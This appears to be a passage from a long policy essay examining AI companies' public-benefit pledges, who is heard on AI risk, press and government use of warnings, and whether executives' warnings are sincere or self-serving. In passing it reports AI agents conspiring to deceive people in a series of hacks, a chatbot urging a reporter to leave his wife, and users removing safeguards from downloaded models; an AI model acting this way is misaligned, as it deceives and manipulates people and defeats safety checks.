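### Who decides, and who is left out

The companies mostly accept the criticism that their gifts are voluntary. Anthropic wrote in June that voluntary action is no substitute for a government response that holds every company to the same standard. Gifts can be faster, though. Anthropic set aside its shares within days of announcing the fund, while the Sanders bill has been waiting since June. It would be a problem if the gifts persuaded lawmakers that they no longer needed to act, and the companies have some interest in that happening. *Anthropic pledges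 at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing its listing while the public was turning against AI. *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child* (Rao, 2026) described Musk's offer as one of the industry's attempts to win over sceptics.

Vagueness is easier to defend in OpenAI's policy paper than in Anthropic's fund. OpenAI could reasonably publish rough ideas and ask for comments, since Congress would have to write the law anyway. Anthropic's fund already holds tens of billions of dollars, and Anthropic has not named anyone outside the company who will oversee it. In October Anthropic promised to publish the details within months, and said it had chosen an ordinary company over a charity so that it could give in different ways. An American charity could not, for example, send money to everyone in a town regardless of need. But a state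 attorney-general can sue a charity that doesn't use its assets for charitable purposes, and nobody has that power over a subsidiary whose owner changes its mind.

Anthropic would probably answer the charge that a donor still controls the money it gives away by pointing to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect four of its seven directors, so the founders do not control the board that controls the fund. This offers some protection, but the existing trustees choose the new ones, and neither workers nor the public have any say. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". The board would find it easy to give money to laid-off workers but harder to support a group that wanted to regulate Anthropic, and the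 company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

Most of the plans cover only the United States. Anthropic said its framework focuses on the United States because Anthropic is an American company, and that it hoped to discuss the same principles with other governments. Congress is unlikely to tax American companies for the benefit of Kenyans, even though those companies earn money from Kenyan customers. Other countries can tax those sales, as Britain has done since 2020 with a 2% tax on large digital companies. Canada planned a similar tax but dropped it in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Private gifts could reach people abroad more easily than tax revenue could. Anthropic's phrase "specific populations" does not limit the fund to Americans, and the windfall clause was meant to benefit all of humanity.

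Even a generous income would leave people without influence over the technology. The fund's shares carry no votes while Anthropic owns them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that such shares generally gain votes when they pass to an outsider, so people who received them could vote at shareholder meetings. The seven co-founders could still outvote them, because they hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on the profits. Musk has similar control of SpaceX. A law that transferred half of either company's ordinary shares to the public would not give the public control unless it also dealt with these special voting rights.

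Altman's slice of computing power has the same gap, since its owner has no say in how the company trains the model. Defenders can answer that most shareholders and pensioners have never run anything and are still glad of the money. That is a good answer as long as the payments are secure. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend because falling oil prices had left the state with a budget deficit. Residents received $1,022 each, instead of the roughly $2,050 the usual formula would have given them. They sued and lost in the state's supreme court, but they could still vote against Walker when he ran for re-election in 2018. He dropped out shortly before the vote, when it was clear that he would lose. People who depended on a company's fund could not vote out the executives who cut their payments.

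## Whether the speakers had the expertise, and how the press and governments used their words

Technology leaders have asked for laws on AI, so it matters whom officials and voters believe, and why. In 2014 people knew Musk for cars and rockets and Hawking for his work on black holes. Neither had done research on AI, but journalists asked both men about it, and policymakers later quoted their answers.

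### Galanos's "expanding experts"

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) sets out a chronology of public warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018 and traces the impact of these statements on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. The sociologist Vassilis Galanos calls the speakers "prestigious commentators", meaning people with authority in one field whom the public also treats as authorities on AI. Galanos describes their knowledge of AI as "questionable" and finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. The paper recommends bringing AI experts into policymaking and calls for more research on the networks between these speakers and on the new institutes that study future risks.

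Studies of expertise often build on the work of Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who treat it as something people acquire by joining a community that already has it. Research in this tradition has mostly compared specialists with the general public. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a doctoral thesis, looks at specialists who move into other fields. It describes the "expanding expert", a scientist who uses the prestige of one field to speak for another. A physicist who comments on AI may reason very well, but has not spent years finding out which promising ideas fail in practice.

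The thesis also helps explain why so few AI researchers spoke up. Galanos interviewed 25 specialists between 2017 and 2020, 19 of them from a joint centre run by two British universities. AI had lost much of its funding more than once after researchers promised too much, and the field had become wary of making public predictions or pressing for a role in regulation. Many interviewees admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. If that is typical, AI researchers would have interests of their own when advising governments, though their technical advice would be better than that of celebrities.

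In the thesis, Galanos is less critical of the speakers and concedes that Hawking, Musk and Tegmark were not completely ignorant of AI research. They spoke out after some AI researchers and roboticists had themselves promoted grand visions of thinking machines.

### What kind of expertise the question needs

The finding that experts were absent fits Musk's and Hawking's interviews better than the debate as a whole. Russell co-wrote the May 2014 article, and many leading AI researchers signed the open letter of January 2015. The finding fits later speakers even less. Hinton and Bengio, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, had won computing's highest award for work on the methods behind modern AI, and Hassabis has since shared a Nobel prize for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A chronology of warnings also cannot show whether the people who gave reassurances were better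 qualified. Two of them, Zuckerberg and Andreessen, made their names with a social network and a web browser rather than in AI research.

A speaker's standing matters most when the audience has to take a claim on trust. Hawking was a physicist, but his answers on Reddit, including the one about an anthill, contained arguments that readers could check for themselves. When Musk told the governors that he had seen the most advanced AI, however, they could only decide whether to believe him. His deleted 2014 comment also relied on inside knowledge, and its forecast was wrong.

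Musk knew more than most outsiders. Collins and Evans distinguish people who can do a field's work from people who have talked with its practitioners long enough to follow their reasoning. Musk had invested in DeepMind and co-chaired OpenAI, so he could probably follow much of that reasoning. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose work Galanos uses, suggested that people in roughly this position tend to be the most certain about a technology, because those who use or promote the results see fewer of the weak points than those who produce the knowledge.

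AI specialists disagree about the existential risk, so their credentials do not settle the question either. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics, said in response to the extinction statement that there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one", according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Hinton has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but three of the five academics who answered the question in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) said no. A journalist can find a qualified professor for either side, and readers may mistake that professor's opinion for the view of the whole field.

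Judging whether AI could end civilisation also takes knowledge from outside computer science. AI researchers know best what current systems can do and how they fail. But people who study businesses may be better at judging whether a company would release a faulty system to beat a rival, and people who study treaties know more about whether hostile governments could agree on limits. Economists have the most relevant training for forecasting wages. Hawking feared that the machines' owners would lobby against sharing the wealth, but neither he nor most AI researchers had special knowledge of politics. No discipline has a record of predicting what happens when machines surpass people in everything, because that has never happened.

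Someone also has to decide which risks are worth taking. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), the philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre on existential risk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks even well-qualified commentators on AI overlook this. A 1% chance of missing a train hardly matters, but if every flight had a 1% chance of crashing, roughly 1,000 airliners would crash every day. Even if an AI researcher is right that catastrophe is unlikely, the public could still reasonably want to spend a lot on preventing it.

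### What newspapers printed

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published over eight months towards the end of Galanos's period. Nearly 60% of the news articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, which ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. A third of the sources came from industry, six times the share from government. Roughly one in six came from universities, though some of these academics may have worked on subjects other than AI.

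Brennen linked this to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A general reporter with an hour to write can quote a chief executive much more easily than test a claim about a neural network. In its announcement, the institute mistakenly wrote that a third of the articles came from industry, when the figure was a third of the sources.

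Musk's name appeared in 88 of the articles, or 12%, which is a lot for one person. But MailOnline published more than half of them. The other five outlets together ran at most 43 in eight months, or about one each per month. The count shows that journalists considered Musk worth mentioning, but not how many people read the articles or believed him. An article that names him in passing also counts the same as one that reports his fears about AI at length. To measure his influence, researchers would need a comparison, for example by randomly assigning readers to see the same article with or without one of his warnings and then asking both groups about AI.

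People also disagree about how prominent the warnings are. Galanos says they dominated the debate, whereas *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* complains that public discussion of AI rarely focuses on existential threats. Both impressions are understandable if most articles are about gadgets but people remember the few frightening ones.

Newspapers could make even a failed gadget sound like a conflict between people and machines. In January 2018 researchers at Heriot-Watt University tried out a robot shop assistant in an Edinburgh supermarket. It could not hold a conversation over the background noise, and after a week the owners asked the researchers to take it back. Galanos recounts in the thesis that the first local report was balanced. By the next day, national newspapers were writing that the shop had "fired" or "sacked" the robot for alarming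 customers. The researchers had learned how to improve the robot, but they also had to deal with complaints from its manufacturer about the bad publicity.

### How wording steers the argument

Critical discourse analysis studies how wording, framing and omission in texts support or challenge power. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) applied this method to 31 texts by well-known commentators on technology, mostly from the year after ChatGPT appeared. They classed 13 as enthusiastic about AI, 10 as catastrophist and 5 as critical of both, while the other 3 presented several views. They identified four recurring themes: comparisons between human and artificial intelligence, descriptions of AI as acting by itself, economic assumptions that favour particular interests, and accounts of the future that leave little room for democratic decisions.

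The headline "AI will take your job" presents AI as acting by itself and leaves out the employer. "Your employer plans to replace you with software" identifies someone whom workers can argue with and legislators can regulate. Musk's image of summoning a demon also includes a person, the one who summons it.

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also checked some claims against the technical research. In 2023 Gates wrote that a sufficiently general learning algorithm would be able to do everything a human brain can, without practical limits on memory or speed. The researchers replied that comparisons like this overlook how differently people and machines learn. A chatbot such as ChatGPT does not keep learning from its conversations, because its developers fix its internal settings when training ends, and it can use only a limited amount of text at a time. That was accurate for the models they described,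 but a machine can outperform people without learning as they do, as AI's results in mathematics have since shown.

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues picked a small number of texts to represent different positions, so their study cannot show how common each theme is. Finding an assumption in a text does not show that the assumption is false. Their argument about democracy is strongest against people who call powerful AI inevitable, as Altman nearly did in his 2015 email to Musk. It is weaker against the pause letter, which asked governments to step in if the companies would not stop.

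*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) is a much larger study. It combines computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The software represented words as points in a mathematical space to capture similarities in meaning, and it identified recurring topics. Anthis and colleagues then asked the professionals what they thought of these topics. The aim was to identify frames, which are habits of interpretation that people use to understand what kind of thing they are dealing with.

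They found three main debates. The first, about method, is whether engineers design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge when they train ever larger systems. The second is whether AI is a tool or something like a mind. The third is about morality, especially whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Professionals used frames to keep up with the news, talk to people outside their field, decide who was responsible for harm, and weigh competing goals.

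Frames make a complicated subject manageable, but Anthis and colleagues warn that people who rely on them are hard to reach with a nuanced position. Hawking had this trouble in 2015 when he argued that a machine could be dangerous without malice, an idea that fits neither the frame of AI as a mere tool nor the frame of AI as an evil mind. Many readers probably also saw Musk's quarrel with Zuckerberg as a simple choice between slowing AI down and speeding it up.

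This study explains how people sort what they hear, but not how much any one speaker changed people's minds. Anthis and colleagues mention an earlier analysis by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of *New York Times* articles, which found that concern about losing control of AI had grown, as had hopes for health care. Both trends could have come from the technology itself, its promoters or its critics.

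### How governments used the warnings

In the thesis, Galanos writes that proposals for regulating AI and robots in 2016 often cited Hawking. Similar ideas reached the European Parliament, where a draft report on robots in May 2016 said that AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades and threaten "the survival of the species". That language was much closer to Hawking's BBC interview than to what robots could do at the time, though the drafters may equally have taken the idea from Bostrom. When the Parliament adopted its resolution in February 2017, it kept only a remark that AI might surpass people in the long term.

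The resolution still suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" in law. In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected that the idea was based on an overestimate of robots and influenced too much by science fiction and sensational news. Their letter supports Galanos's complaint about the quality of the debate, but it also shows that experts were able to take part in it.

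The Obama administration concluded in an October 2016 report that the long-term danger from superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The British government asked the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran an AI company, to write its 2017 review of the industry. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 advisers on AI, including AI researchers as well as Tallinn. Famous speakers may have helped to put AI on the agenda in all three places, but they did not replace the specialists.

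The number of times a warning is quoted is also a poor measure of how many people believe it. The Lisbon Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020), a discussion paper from a Brussels think tank, opens with Hawking's line about the end of the human race and Musk's about the demon, then asks whether these claims are true or merely the "hype-filled concerns" of people brought up on science fiction. Anyone who measured the two men's influence by searching for their names would count this paper as evidence of it.

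Officials may also quote a famous outsider because he supports what they already want to do. In 1973 James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Cuts to AI research followed. As Galanos notes, the historian Jon Agar found archival evidence that the council had steered Lighthill towards this judgement. Lighthill's criticism damaged AI research, and much of his influence came from the officials who had chosen him.

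The clearest case of a government repeating the warnings came in September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) mentions the episode. The statement cannot have prompted the EU's main AI law, which the Commission had proposed more than two years earlier. In the same speech, von der Leyen offered European AI start-ups time on public supercomputers, which would help them build larger models.

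Britain went further. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in May 2023, and his government's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. That November he held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The company heads had access to Sunak, and the timing suggests that they influenced him, although ChatGPT had already made AI an urgent subject for governments.

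Sunak ended the summit by interviewing Musk on stage. PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"* reports that AI experts called the plan for the event "undemocratic", a complaint much like Galanos's. But the summit also gave AI researchers a lasting role. Britain hired some of them for a new institute to test advanced models, and Bengio agreed to lead what became the *International AI Safety Report*.

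### Voters and legislators in 2025 and 2026

Americans grew more worried about AI in the year when the warnings were most prominent. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center found that 38% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share rose to 52% in August 2023 and was still 50% in 2025. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared between the first two surveys, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time in those months, so the figures are not enough to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product.

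People's responses also depend on whom they trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey of Americans and found broad support for regulating AI. People who trusted the government more were keener on regulation, while people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. So when the head of an AI company asks for strict laws, the people most likely to believe the warning tend to be the least keen on those laws. But the survey took place before AI company heads called for a slowdown, and a warning from someone they trust might change these people's minds.

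By October 2026 most American voters thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and they wanted new rules, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). This majority gives politicians a reason to act but little guidance on which law to pass, because "risks" could mean extinction to one voter and a lost job or a fake video to another.

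Researchers know less about politicians' views on AI than about the public's. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports on surveys from 2022 and 2023, notes that relatively few studies cover political elites. Most of the evidence is therefore what politicians say and how they vote. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year limit on state AI laws, although Altman had told senators two months earlier that he wanted one federal framework. Senators who opposed the limit talked mainly about protecting children and artists and about states' rights, which are reasons to regulate AI that don't depend on forecasts of extinction.

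The warnings of September 2026 got a much faster reaction. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the alarm on 11 September, after Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity and a day before Amodei called for a slowdown. One House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Three days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Congress still didn't agree on what to do. Senators from both parties were discussing a bill, and OpenAI was the most supportive of those talks. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that neither Congress nor the president was in a hurry.

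President Trump attacked Amodei and the other executives who wanted regulation. The headline of *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quotes the phrase "a sick conspiracy". *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) reports that Trump also called the warnings a "HOAX" and said he was the only guardrail AI needed. Democrats saw an opening before the midterm elections. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said a capable president would rush inspectors into the leading laboratories and work towards an international treaty.

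This made the danger from AI a more partisan question than it had been in 2023, when senators of both parties listened politely to Altman. Voters who have no way to judge a claim about AI agents may now follow their party. Politicians were also reacting to events as well as to the company heads' words. Colvin notes that Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for more oversight after a series of hacks in which AI agents had conspired to deceive people. Those hacks would have alarmed some legislators even if the executives had said nothing.

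California acted first. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies and "kill switches" to shut their systems down. The state had passed the law before the September warnings, so the warnings affected its timing more than its content. Newsom, whom many expect to run for president, said California would do what it could but Washington needed "to do its job".

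## Are the warnings sincere or self-serving?

When President Trump called the demands for regulation a conspiracy, he joined an argument that critics on the left had made popular. They said that the heads of AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products or to put off regulation. By late 2024 Ted Cruz and JD Vance were making versions of the same charge, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*

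A selfish motive would not make the warnings false. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported a law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to win customers. They had a point about the company's interests, but cigarettes were still deadly. Motives still matter with AI because outsiders cannot check much of what company heads say about unreleased models, and those company heads are also proposing the rules.

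### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that the speakers believe what they say. Lovely asked an employee of a leading AI company whether the industry's founders took the risk of extinction seriously. The employee, who had discussed it privately with "basically everyone relevant", answered, "Usually it's quite a genuine concern." But the employee was anonymous and may have wanted to protect colleagues.

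Others see the warnings as advertising. They argue that a product that might end the world sounds powerful, so businesses will want to buy it before their competitors do. Bareis argues in *Ask Me Anything!* that start-ups have to promise investors something that will upend whole industries, and that talk of doom attracts attention just as well as talk of paradise. Rehak (2025) likewise suggests in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that business motives may help to keep human-level AI in the news, but does not test the idea.

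David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules that govern them to their own advantage. A company might also issue warnings to look responsible. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) discusses "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to protect a company's reputation without limiting what it does.

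The last explanation requires no dishonesty. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) defines the doctrine as an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. Someone with this trust who learns that AI is dangerous will want to build a safer AI, and may never seriously consider not building AI at all.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
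|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | The same warnings in private, and before the speaker had anything to sell | Private messages that dismiss the danger |
| Advertising | The loudest warnings when a company needs investors or customers | Warnings that continue when they hurt the business |
| Regulatory capture | Support for rules that cost rivals more | Large companies fighting rules that exempt small ones |
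| Wish to look responsible | Voluntary promises, and quiet resistance to binding law | Money spent on getting a binding law passed |
| Faith in technology | More technology as the answer to every danger | Willingness to stop building |

The same person's warnings can be both sincere and self-serving. A founder can worry deeply about AI and still prefer regulation that rivals would find hardest to meet.

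### What studies of the texts found

Pérez-Urbina began with 19 people who have a large say in how AI is funded and built: 11 chief executives, three chief technology officers and five managing partners of investment firms. A search in March 2025 found 32 texts, each at least 750 words long and published since 2017, in which they discussed the effects of AI or technology on society. Pérez-Urbina kept 14 of them, two each by the seven people who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Khosla, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and the investor Hemant Taneja. Musk and Hassabis are missing because the rules excluded tweets and most spoken remarks.

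Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences. Twelve labels marked aspects of the doctrine, such as the promise of a utopia, and ten marked ways of responding to a concern, such as dismissing it or proposing a technical fix. The stronger labels counted double. In a 2,000-word text, for example, six sentences presenting technology as the engine of progress would add 6 points, which is three per 1,000 words, doubled. Sentences that contradicted the doctrine, admitted a risk or proposed a solution outside technology subtracted points.

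The seven leaders differed widely. Both of Andreessen's essays gave extreme and one-sided support to the doctrine, while Amodei's remarks at the British safety summit in 2023 scored strongly against it. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of a near-utopian future with the claim that technology drives progress. Thirteen texts acknowledged risks, and in each the author went on to justify or resolve them in a way that favoured technology. The other, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledged none. The faith-in-technology explanation predicts this pattern, but most people who admit a danger also propose something to do about it. The labels cannot distinguish a good technical fix from a bad one, so an engineer who suggests better locks for a laboratory's computers scores the same as one who suggests chatbots as a cure for loneliness.

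Pérez-Urbina also reports that support for the doctrine generally increased after the release of ChatGPT, and that the leaders' views moved further apart. Five of the seven scored higher in their later text. But only Pichai and Khosla have one text from before the release and one from after it. Both of Taneja's came before, and both texts from each of the other four came after. Ten of the 14 texts date from after the release, so most of the extreme scores would probably come from that period even if nothing had changed. The texts do show that Pichai became much more enthusiastic between 2020 and 2025, as did Khosla between 2017 and 2024.

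Bareis interpreted the material instead of scoring it. It covered November 2022 to August 2024 and came from the main chatbots' websites, public statements by 19 prominent people and articles in *The New York Times*. Bareis found four elements that together built up the hype. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, with invitations such as "Ask me anything!" Users and journalists focused on chatbots' creepy behavior, as when Microsoft's chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife. The press described a battle between giant companies, and famous people predicted either salvation or doom.

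Some of this fits the advertising explanation poorly. *The New York Times* used the language of battle more than the executives did, and Pichai told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. The 19 people also include Bengio, a university professor who does not sell a chatbot. Bareis argues that people who create hype do not care whether their statements are true, but the evidence for this claim about their minds is what they said in public. Bareis also did not examine investment, so the study cannot show whether talk of doom raised any money.

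Wilfley and colleagues counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025 and examined 30 research publications. Only 16 of the articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word, and the one with the most mentions announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. In 2024 such words appeared 7 times on the website, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "risk" appeared 386 times. Of the 52 research articles OpenAI had filed under "Ethics & Safety", 7 used the word "ethics" in the text.

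Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI was ethics-washing, but a company using ethical language to improve its image would presumably use more of it. The charge would fit OpenAI's talk of safety better, but proving it would require comparing that talk with what OpenAI did, which Wilfley and colleagues leave to future research. Word counts can also mislead. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly because OpenAI was working on a kind of machine learning in which a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its next action.

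A sincere warning and a self-serving one can use the same words, so no analysis of published texts can tell them apart. Pérez-Urbina accepts that the scores do not measure belief, and recommends comparing what companies say with how they lobby and invest.

### Who plays the danger down

Lovely argued in December 2024 that if fear of extinction helped the largest technology companies, their leaders should be spreading it. Nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms at the time, but Musk was the only current head of a big technology company who said explicitly that AI could wipe out humanity. Nadella of Microsoft had said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Huang had told a reporter that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Kevin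 Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was a rare exception in signing the extinction statement.

According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, cited in Obsolete, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg brought several of Facebook's AI researchers, including LeCun, because he did not want lawmakers to think the company's work on AI would do harm.

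This is strong evidence against a conspiracy of the largest companies, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic in their early years. Amazon and Nvidia already had plenty of customers, so they had little to gain from alarm and a lot to lose from regulation. Bareis's argument is about young companies with no profits and one remarkable model, whose incentives are different.

Lovely also argues that AI company heads soften their warnings as their firms grow. In June 2015 Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023 he no longer thought everyone would go extinct. In an essay in September 2024, the only drawback he mentioned was disruption to jobs. Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits the next month, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely thinks that investors,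 lawyers and fear of regulation had made both men more careful, though they may also have changed their minds.

Since then the warnings have become louder again. Amodei warned of the dangers again in January 2026, while objecting to people who think about them in a "quasi-religious way", and by the autumn he and Altman both wanted limits on AI's progress. Their companies were far larger than in 2024, so leaders do not always stop warning about AI as their companies grow. People who respond to evidence would become more alarmed after a series of serious incidents, but so would people who follow the public mood.

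The autumn warnings were not obviously good for business. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and the White House had come to see AI's leaders as a political liability. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. An executive who warns that AI is improving dangerously fast is also telling investors that it is improving fast. Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to explain as a sales pitch, because it gave investors reason to think the next product might be late.

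### Statements made early or in private

Ten months before he and Musk announced OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, more than four years before he founded Anthropic. Neither had an AI company of his own to promote at the time. This is good evidence that both men once believed in the danger, but weaker evidence that they still do, since people can keep repeating a claim because it has become convenient.

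Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many private messages public. In one, from January 2016, Ilya Sutskever told the other founders that if they published everything, someone unscrupulous could use it to build an unsafe AI. He said OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to powerful AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." A month earlier, OpenAI had publicly said it would encourage its researchers to publish.

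The exchange suggests that the founders really did fear AI but were not fully frank about their openness. Other documents show ordinary ambition. In a private journal from 2017, Greg Brockman asked what would get him to $1 billion. A person can want to be rich and still fear AI, but wanting to be rich gives them a reason to believe that building AI is responsible. Lawyers chose these documents to win a case, so they are not a fair sample. Still, the best-known ones do not show a founder dismissing the danger in private, which would have been the strongest evidence that the warnings were advertising.

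### The laws that companies supported and opposed

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was a good test of regulatory capture, because it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and left most start-ups alone. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, which is not what we would expect if large companies wanted safety rules to keep out competitors. Musk supported it even though it would have covered xAI. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

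OpenAI's record fits better with a wish to look responsible. *Time* magazine revealed in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 from automatically counting as high-risk under the EU's AI law. A month before the story, Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. OpenAI could reasonably argue that GPT-3 was too weak to be dangerous. But the company asked for strict rules on future systems after trying to loosen the rules on a system it was selling.

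Anthropic has a better claim to have backed binding law. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such plans, so the law required little new of it. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. An opposing group that wants lighter rules had raised more than $100 million, with Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman among its main donors. Amodei says Anthropic has also promoted controls on chip exports. Those controls could reduce the danger from authoritarian states, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so it is hard to infer a motive from Anthropic's support for them.

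Sacks renewed the charge of regulatory capture when Amodei published his plan for a law on 30 November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The economics is sound, because if audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with sales of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of its revenue on them, while a company with sales of $40 million would spend half.

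The argument works only if the small company has to comply. A business that adapts a small model would normally fall far below the computing threshold in Amodei's June proposal. Sacks's objection is stronger for a new company that wants to compete at the frontier, because it would have to pay for audits before it had much income. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would instead hold back the leaders and give others time to catch up. VandeHei and Allen also mention safety advocates' reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when users can download them and remove their safeguards. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if lawmakers accepted that reply and extended the rules to small models.

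### Slowing down alone or together

In September, Sacks had proposed his own test of the companies, advising them to slow down themselves and ask for nothing in return. Constantin (2026) reported this advice in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. Sacks's challenge is reasonable, since nobody was forcing the companies to train larger models. They reply, as Musk did in 2017, that none of them can risk slowing down unless the others do too.

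But competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. On 18 September four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (the part of SpaceX that makes Grok) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared.

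The plaintiffs also point to the July letter from AI company employees, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption from competition law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, accepts that AI could "kill us all", but thinks private agreements between the companies make this more likely.

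None of the four companies had commented by the day after the filing, but some of their earlier statements bear on the case. In his essay, Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests that he knew about the legal problem and wanted permission first. Altman was less cautious and wrote that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs will probably quote that remark, though he was talking about giving the public confidence in safety. American courts do not usually treat similar public statements as proof of an agreement, so the plaintiffs will need evidence that the companies made promises to one another.

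Whatever the court decides, the suit points to a selfish reason for a joint slowdown. If all the leading companies trained new frontier models less often, each could save billions of dollars and still charge the same subscription price. A company that slows down alone also saves money but risks losing customers, so acting alone is better evidence of sincerity than joining an agreement.

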